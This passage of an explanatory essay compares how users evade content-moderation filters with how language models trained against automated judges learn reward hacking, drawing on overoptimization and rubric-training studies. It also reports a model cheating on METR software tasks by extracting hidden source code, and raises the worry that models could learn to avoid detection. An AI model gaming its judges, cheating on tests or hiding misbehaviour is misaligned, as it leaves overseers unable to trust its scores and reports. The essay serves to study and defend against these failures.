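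A vague notice like this is a bigger problem for the nurse than for someone who runs many disposable accounts. That person can lose several accounts while working out what the filter reacts to, but the nurse can't experiment because she has one account and a reputation. Secrecy also encourages the false beliefs that lead people to alter harmless words. If a platform's rule depends on a short list of words, disclosing the trigger reveals nearly the whole rule. Disclosure helps evaders less if the decision rests on where a link leads or how an account behaves, because those are harder to change.

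Platforms can also share information in ways that help appeals more than evasion. They can quote the sentence at issue without giving a score, or have a person explain the decision during an appeal. In March 2026, Meta introduced an AI assistant that shows users why Meta removed their content, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* describes more specific notices for posts that Meta removes after governments report them as illegal, which nearly all affected users now receive. These removals are easier to explain because citing a government's request reveals nothing about Meta's filters.

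### Why removal counts can't show evasion

Platforms mostly publish counts of removed posts. If mistakes are left out, the count is

posts removed = violating posts × share caught

A platform that catches 90% of 1,000 violating posts removes 900. If violations double to 2,000 and evasion cuts the share caught to 45%, it still removes 900. A falling count is also ambiguous, because people may have broken the rules less or evaded more, or the platform may have raised its threshold for removing posts, as Meta did in 2025.

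A company may also change what it counts. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to Global Dating Insights, but that total included comments for the first time, so it can't be compared directly with earlier totals.

As with TikTok's figures, the share found before users complained doesn't show how much Meta misses. Meta put that share at over 97% for child exploitation material in the first half of 2026. If evasion fooled users as well as the software, the share could stay that high while Meta missed more and more.

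### Measuring prevalence by sampling

Prevalence sampling, in which people label a random sample of views, avoids this problem because it doesn't start from the posts the platform caught. A post that got past the software has the same chance of selection as any other post with as many views. Like Meta, YouTube publishes a figure of this kind, which it calls the violative view rate.

Since violations are rare, the samples have to be large. If 0.20% of views go to violating posts, a simple random sample of 100,000 views contains about 200 of them, and chance can move the estimate by about 0.03 percentage points either way. To tell whether a rise from 0.20% to 0.21% was due to chance, a company would need to label about 1.5 million views in each period. Companies can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from posts that are likely to violate, then correcting for this in the calculation.

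Prevalence also changes for reasons unrelated to evasion. The table shows Meta's estimates for violent and graphic content on Facebook, taken from its enforcement report and integrity updates, with the company's explanation for each change.

| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
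| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in reviewer training and procedures |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The estimate roughly tripled in a year and a half. Meta's explanations include changes in users' behavior, in enforcement and in the measurement itself. Each may be right, but outsiders can't check them. The estimate's fall in late 2025 is the best sign that updating detection software can reduce what people see, but two quarters later the estimate was slightly above its earlier level.

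The more serious weakness for measuring evasion is that human labelers can miss coded language too. In a hypothetical example, violating posts always receive 0.20% of views, and labelers recognize every plainly worded violation but only one in five coded ones. If a quarter of the violating views go to coded posts, the platform's estimate is 0.16%. If users adapt until half of them do, the estimate falls to 0.12%. The platform would report a drop of a quarter even though violating posts still receive 0.20% of views.

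Platforms can correct for missed coded content if they keep their old samples. After moderators learn a new code, they can relabel samples from earlier months to see how much they missed. Platforms can also employ labelers from the relevant communities, who are more likely to know the codes.

To measure evasion, a platform could take the sampled violations that its software missed, restore the plain wording and run the software again. If the software now flags a post, the altered wording caused the miss. If it still doesn't, the post was an ordinary false negative. Only the platform can do this, because outsiders can't run its current classifiers.

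Meta uses AI to help measure the prevalence of harmful posts, which makes larger samples affordable but is risky if the measuring model resembles the one that moderates. Two models with similar training may miss the same codes, and harmful posts that the moderating model had passed would then be counted as harmless.

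## What the moderation record suggests about training AI against cheap judges

Companies that build language models also rely on cheap judges, which are automated scorers that stand in for human experts. They do this because a model in training writes far more answers than experts can grade. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score high only because the judge is wrong. The moderation record shows what happens when people adapt to a fixed check, although a model in training differs from a platform user in several ways.

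### How a judge's score trains a model

One common judge is the reward model, which engineers train to predict which of two answers people will prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score *r*. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

If the scores are 2 and 1, the chance is about 73%.

A language model can also act as the judge, often using a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria such as "mentions when to see a doctor". The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. For math problems and other questions with a known answer, a checker can compare the final answer with a stored one.

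In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, the judge scores them, and the training software adjusts the model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely. In best-of-*n* selection, the software generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model.

Suppose a judge mistakenly gives a small bonus to answers that open with a bulleted summary. If two of 16 equally good answers happen to open that way, they score above the group's average, and training makes such openings slightly more likely. After hundreds of rounds, nearly every answer may open with a summary. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that reward hacking, or raising the score without doing the task better, needs only repeated feedback. The model doesn't need to know how the judge works or aim to fool it. The closest parallel on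 a platform is someone who copies a respelling from their feed without thinking about a filter.

### Mistakes planted in a judge

Researchers usually can't tell when a model begins to exploit a judge, because they don't know the judge's mistakes in advance. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solved this by adding known mistakes to the judge's scores. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, against a larger model that acted as judge, and added 0.5 to the score whenever an answer contained certain words, included a blessing, praised itself, or used a particular format. Each of the eight runs rewarded one of these features and used either instruction-following tasks or medical questions.

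The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478 of training. The other two runs rewarded blessings in instruction-following tasks and the special format in medical answers. The researchers suspect that the model rarely produced these features by chance, so training had little to reinforce.

Features that already tended to appear in good answers were exploited sooner. In the instruction-following tasks, the chosen words were slightly more common in successful answers, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise, which was more common in unsuccessful answers, was not exploited until step 478.

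The planted mistakes also hurt the model's performance on a medical test. It scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with the unaltered judge. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered its score to 36.1, while training with the bonus for certain words raised it only to 44.4. A bonus of 0.5 is probably larger and more consistent than most natural mistakes, so these runs are better evidence that training can exploit a judge than of how soon it usually does.

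### The first measurements of overoptimization

Overoptimization means training so hard on a stand-in score that true quality falls while the score rises. Measuring it requires a record of true quality, which is expensive to get from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labeled by the gold model. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for those answers.

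They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. It is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-*n* selection it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score *R* followed these formulas:

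best-of-*n* selection: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* *d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the proxy and on the method. In an example with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, best-of-*n* selection gives:

| Distance *d* | Gain, *a* *d* | Loss, *b* *d*² | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 1.875 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | **2.5** |
| 7.5 | 7.5 | 5.625 | 1.875 |
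| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 14.4 | −2.4 |

True reward peaks at *d* = 5 and returns to zero at *d* = 10, where the selected answers are no better than the starting model's. Beyond that they are worse. For any *a* and *b*, the peak is at *a* / (2*b*), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. In the reinforcement learning formula, the peak is at e^(*a*/*b* − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers don't expect that formula to hold very close to the start.

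Two effects produce these curves. The first is selection for noise. If a proxy's score were true quality plus random noise, selecting for a high score would select partly for noise. With equal variation in quality and noise, only half of any rise in the score would reflect better quality, but true quality would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the second effect, in which answers move away from the kind in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

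The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data led to better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimized about as much as one with 1.2 billion. However, the gold model was a reward model from the same family as the proxies, so it may have shared some of their errors. The researchers also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and that the formulas might fail for models that could.

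*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for true quality.

### How much more data helps

A developer might hope to prevent overoptimization by collecting more human comparisons for the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. In their theoretical model, no method can raise true reward by more than

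*σ* √(2 min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

Here *σ* is the spread in answer quality, *K* is the KL divergence allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. Once *K* exceeds roughly the logarithm of *pM*, the data can't support any more improvement, and further optimization only adds risk.

The best true reward in their experiments did rise about as slowly as √log *M*, which grows by only about 40% when the number of comparisons increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000. The results clearly rule out growth proportional to *M* or √*M*, but they distinguish less clearly between √log *M* and log *M*, which fitted about equally well for the smallest proxies. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a model on the scores, and Aouad and colleagues list tests with real training and human preferences as future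 work.

### Training against language-model judges

Two studies in 2026 found the same rise and fall with rubrics and language-model judges, which developers now use for medical advice and other tasks without a single right answer.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model against either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they identified the rubric criteria that the training judge had started to credit, and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same criteria. They counted a new credit as incorrect only if all three models rejected it, so their figures are conservative.

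| Training judge | Field | Criteria wrongly credited before training, share of all judgments | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The two percentage columns have different denominators, but the contrast still matters when choosing a judge. A judge that wrongly credited one criterion in ten on the untrained model's answers was wrong about most of the new credits by the end of training. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

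The stronger judge didn't fix every problem, because the rubric was incomplete. On medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4%. With training, the answers became more complete but also much longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only about 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. A moderation word list has a similar gap, since it covers only the terms its writers thought to include.

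The second study, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same test answers at 20 times the price. The cheap judge's score climbed to 72%, while the expensive judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the expensive judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content.

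A constant difference between the two judges' scores could mean only that one is stricter, but strictness wouldn't explain why one score falls while the other rises. The expensive judge could have become less reliable as the answers changed, but the empty templates suggest that quality did fall.

Their fix drops a random 30–50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, dropping half the criteria raised the expensive judge's score by 2 points on medical questions and 7 on science. Madden and colleagues randomly flipped bits in image hashes for a similar purpose. In both cases the randomness slows adaptation without stopping it. With half the criteria dropped, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when none were dropped. Dropping 60% made medical results slightly worse than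 dropping none. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences could be due to chance.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two likelihoods move closer together as the model absorbs the rubric. In all four main runs, they were closest within 100 steps of the point where the expensive panel's score peaked. The cheap judge's own score didn't show when to stop, because it kept rising until the end or nearly so.

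### Random mistakes do less harm than repeatable ones

An error rate alone doesn't show how much a judge will damage training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on checkers, gives a formula for the strength of the training signal when mistakes are random:

*J* = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate)

Here a false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. If both rates are 5%, *J* is 0.9. If both are 30%, *J* is 0.4, so the training signal is much weaker but still points the right way. If both are 50%, the checker is no better than chance and *J* is zero.

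Models tolerate random mistakes by the checker they are trained against fairly well. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added errors to a checker's verdicts and recorded the model's best score on unit tests, which check whether a program works. The score was 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, 0.869 at 30% and 0.781 at 50%. The last score is presumably close to what the model could do without useful feedback, so most of the benefit of training remained at error rates of 30%. Most settings had only one run, and the best score doesn't show any later decline.

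A model can't exploit a judge's random mistakes because no feature of an answer predicts them. The mistakes that Mahmoud and colleagues found were predictable. Of the 53,447 times a judge wrongly gave credit, 36% were for answers that met only part of a criterion. In about 35%, the judge credited something the answer hadn't stated, and in the rest it accepted a loosely related point. The weak and strong judges made the three kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many mistakes.

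### How scoring can change a headline result

Mistaken credit also affects tests of finished models. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

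The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats those attempts. If it counts them as failures, the time horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, but the interval widens to between 13 and 11,400 hours because several informative long tasks have no data left. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

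These test results don't show whether training against a faulty judge caused the cheating. METR notes that the wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. But the figures show how much a checker's mistakes can matter, since a checker that missed all the cheating would have produced the largest estimate.

### What carries over from moderation

A fixed judge gets worse as the answers change, much as a classifier trained before "unalive" spread misses the term. A judge with high accuracy on a fixed test set may fail to distinguish good answers from bad once training has changed the answers, according to *EvoRS* (2026). *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes a related problem, saturation, in which nearly every answer meets a rubric's criteria and the score no longer separates good answers from better ones.

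Updating the judge helps, as updating a classifier does. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of training in *k* rounds, with a new reward model based on fresh human comparisons in each. If the constants stay the same, the true reward rises by *b* *d* log *k*. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and *d* = 2.7, the reward is about 1.4 after one round and 3.2 after four. The benefit must level off eventually, but the researchers hadn't tested after how many rounds.

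The new labels need to come from outside the system. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a judge and a model that adapt only to each other can settle on the same shortcuts. Meta runs a similar risk if the model that measures harmful posts misses the same codes as the model that removes them.

Stricter judges reject more good work, as stricter moderation thresholds do. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of bad answers and rejects 5% of good ones, so *J* is 0.85. A stricter version accepts only 2% of bad answers but rejects 30% of good ones, and *J* falls to 0.68. If the mistakes are random, a model learns less from the stricter judge. That judge may still be the better choice if the additional bad answers it rejects share a pattern that training could exploit.

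*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that math checkers with rigid matching rules mark many valid answers wrong, which deprives the model being trained of useful feedback, while language-model judges tend to give too much credit. It tests a kind of appeal, in which a small language model rechecks only the answers that the rules rejected. These appeals can't correct wrong answers that the rules accepted, just as user appeals don't find harmful posts that stayed up.

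A falling count of rejected answers can mislead in the same way as a falling count of removed posts, because the model may be writing fewer bad answers or the judge may be missing more of them. Late in training in the medical runs by Yang and colleagues, the cheap judge gave answers to training questions 98% of the available reward, while the expensive judge's scores for answers to other medical questions were falling.

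METR similarly says that if future models showed much less misbehavior, it might worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

### Where a trained model differs from a platform user

People who alter a post to get past a filter can only change it so much, because their audience still has to understand it. A trained model has no such limit unless the judge imposes one. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science questions, every answer late in the ordinary training run ran to the maximum length. A person who wrote posts like that would soon lose their readers, but the judge kept giving the answers high scores. Moderation data may therefore understate how far a model can drift from useful answers.

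Developers can set a substitute limit by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point. In the 2022 experiments, this penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. It prevented some of the decline in true reward but didn't raise the best true reward at a given distance from the starting point.

Training also involves trying far more variants than a user can. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on 12,519 medical questions, going through them five times. Their method needs at least two answers to each question, so the judge scored at least 125,000 answers, and every score helped to adjust the model. An ordinary user posts a few versions and learns only whether each one stayed up. In the image-hashing studies, the number of trials was the most obvious reason one group evaded PDQ much more often than another.

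An attacker can run thousands of trials on a single image, but training spreads its trials over thousands of questions, so it should favor shortcuts that work on many of them, such as a standard layout. These shortcuts do more damage, but a person may also notice them more easily.

Developers' biggest advantage is that they control the model. A platform can't undo what its users have learned, but a developer can return to an earlier saved version, correct the judge and train again, or change the training data. Developers can also look for a checker's mistakes in advance by feeding it wrong answers to see which it accepts, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* does. They can read everything the model writes in training without intruding on anyone's privacy. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that reads training logs and looks for the step where the model began to exploit a judge.

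A mistaken rejection also does less harm in training than in moderation. Denying a model credit for a good answer slows its learning a little, but a nurse who wrongly loses her account has no easy way to get it back.

None of these advantages help developers who don't know that something has gone wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows mathematically that when the checker is fixed, what developers can observe during training is, in general, not enough to detect the wrong answers it accepts. Developers need other information about correctness. In the paper's experiments, auditing only some of the answers reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

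### Confident mistakes and random checks

Audits work only if they include the answers that the judge got wrong. A platform that sends only doubtful posts to a language model never rechecks the respelled caption that its classifier scored 0.27. Developers who send only uncertain verdicts to experts likewise miss the judge's confident mistakes. *AURA* (Zhang and Hung, 2026), for example, proposes a method for auditing judges that gives uncertain comparisons priority for human review.

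This kind of escalation saves money. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested fast decision models that judge every answer first and pass uncertain cases to Claude Opus. On one benchmark, a strong first judge escalated 10% of cases, and the pair reached 90.7% accuracy. Opus alone reached 91.7% at nearly seven times the cost. With a weaker first judge, the pair had to escalate 80% of cases to come within a point of Opus.

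But escalation can't correct mistakes that the first judge makes with confidence. Suppose a judge confidently passes 10,000 outputs, of which 300 are bad. If experts check only uncertain outputs, they will find none of the 300, however many uncertain cases they check. If they instead check 200 of the 10,000 at random, they will find 200 × 0.03 = 6 bad outputs on average. The chance that they miss all of them is

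0.97²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002

or about 0.2%. The other 294 or so bad outputs remain, but the experts now know that the problem exists and have examples of it. They can look for a pattern and search the rest for it. The estimate is rough. If they find exactly six, the true share of bad outputs could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%.

Random checks work less well for rare problems. If only 10 of the 10,000 outputs were bad, a random check of 200 would miss all of them about 82% of the time, and experts would need to check about 2,600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Developers would also need a targeted search for rare but dangerous outputs, such as instructions for making a weapon.

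Adding a second automated judge is cheaper than random checks by experts, but the two judges may make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models repeated 73 of 84 confident errors by one fast decision model and 82 of 84 by another. Some of these apparent errors may instead be mistakes in the benchmark's labels. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that wrong labels accounted for most of the confident "errors" on one of its three benchmarks.

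The validity of a random human check doesn't depend on the judges. In simulations for *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), every judge failed on the same 8% or so of cases, but the estimates of quality remained valid because people had checked a random sample. Better judges only reduced the number of human labels needed.

Developers can combine the two methods by checking uncertain outputs more often while giving every confident output a known chance of selection. In the example, each of the 10,000 outputs had a 2% chance, so each bad one the experts found represents 50, and six represent 300. Platforms make the same correction when they sample suspicious posts more heavily to estimate prevalence.

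The checks also have to continue as the model changes, because a judge's error rates depend on the answers it scores. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns against assuming that rates measured on one AI agent apply to another. The same caution applies to successive versions of a model in training. Training favors whatever the judge wrongly accepts, so the judge could pass more bad outputs in later rounds.

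Experts make mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that developers who treat human labels as the truth measure only how well a judge agrees with the labelers. If the experts in the example recognized only 80% of bad outputs, they would find 4.8 on average instead of six and estimate the share at 2.4% instead of 3%. Their chance of finding none would rise from 0.2% to about 0.8%. The error would be much larger if training had produced answers that fool experts as well as the judge, just as a new code word can get past both a platform's software and the people who label its samples.
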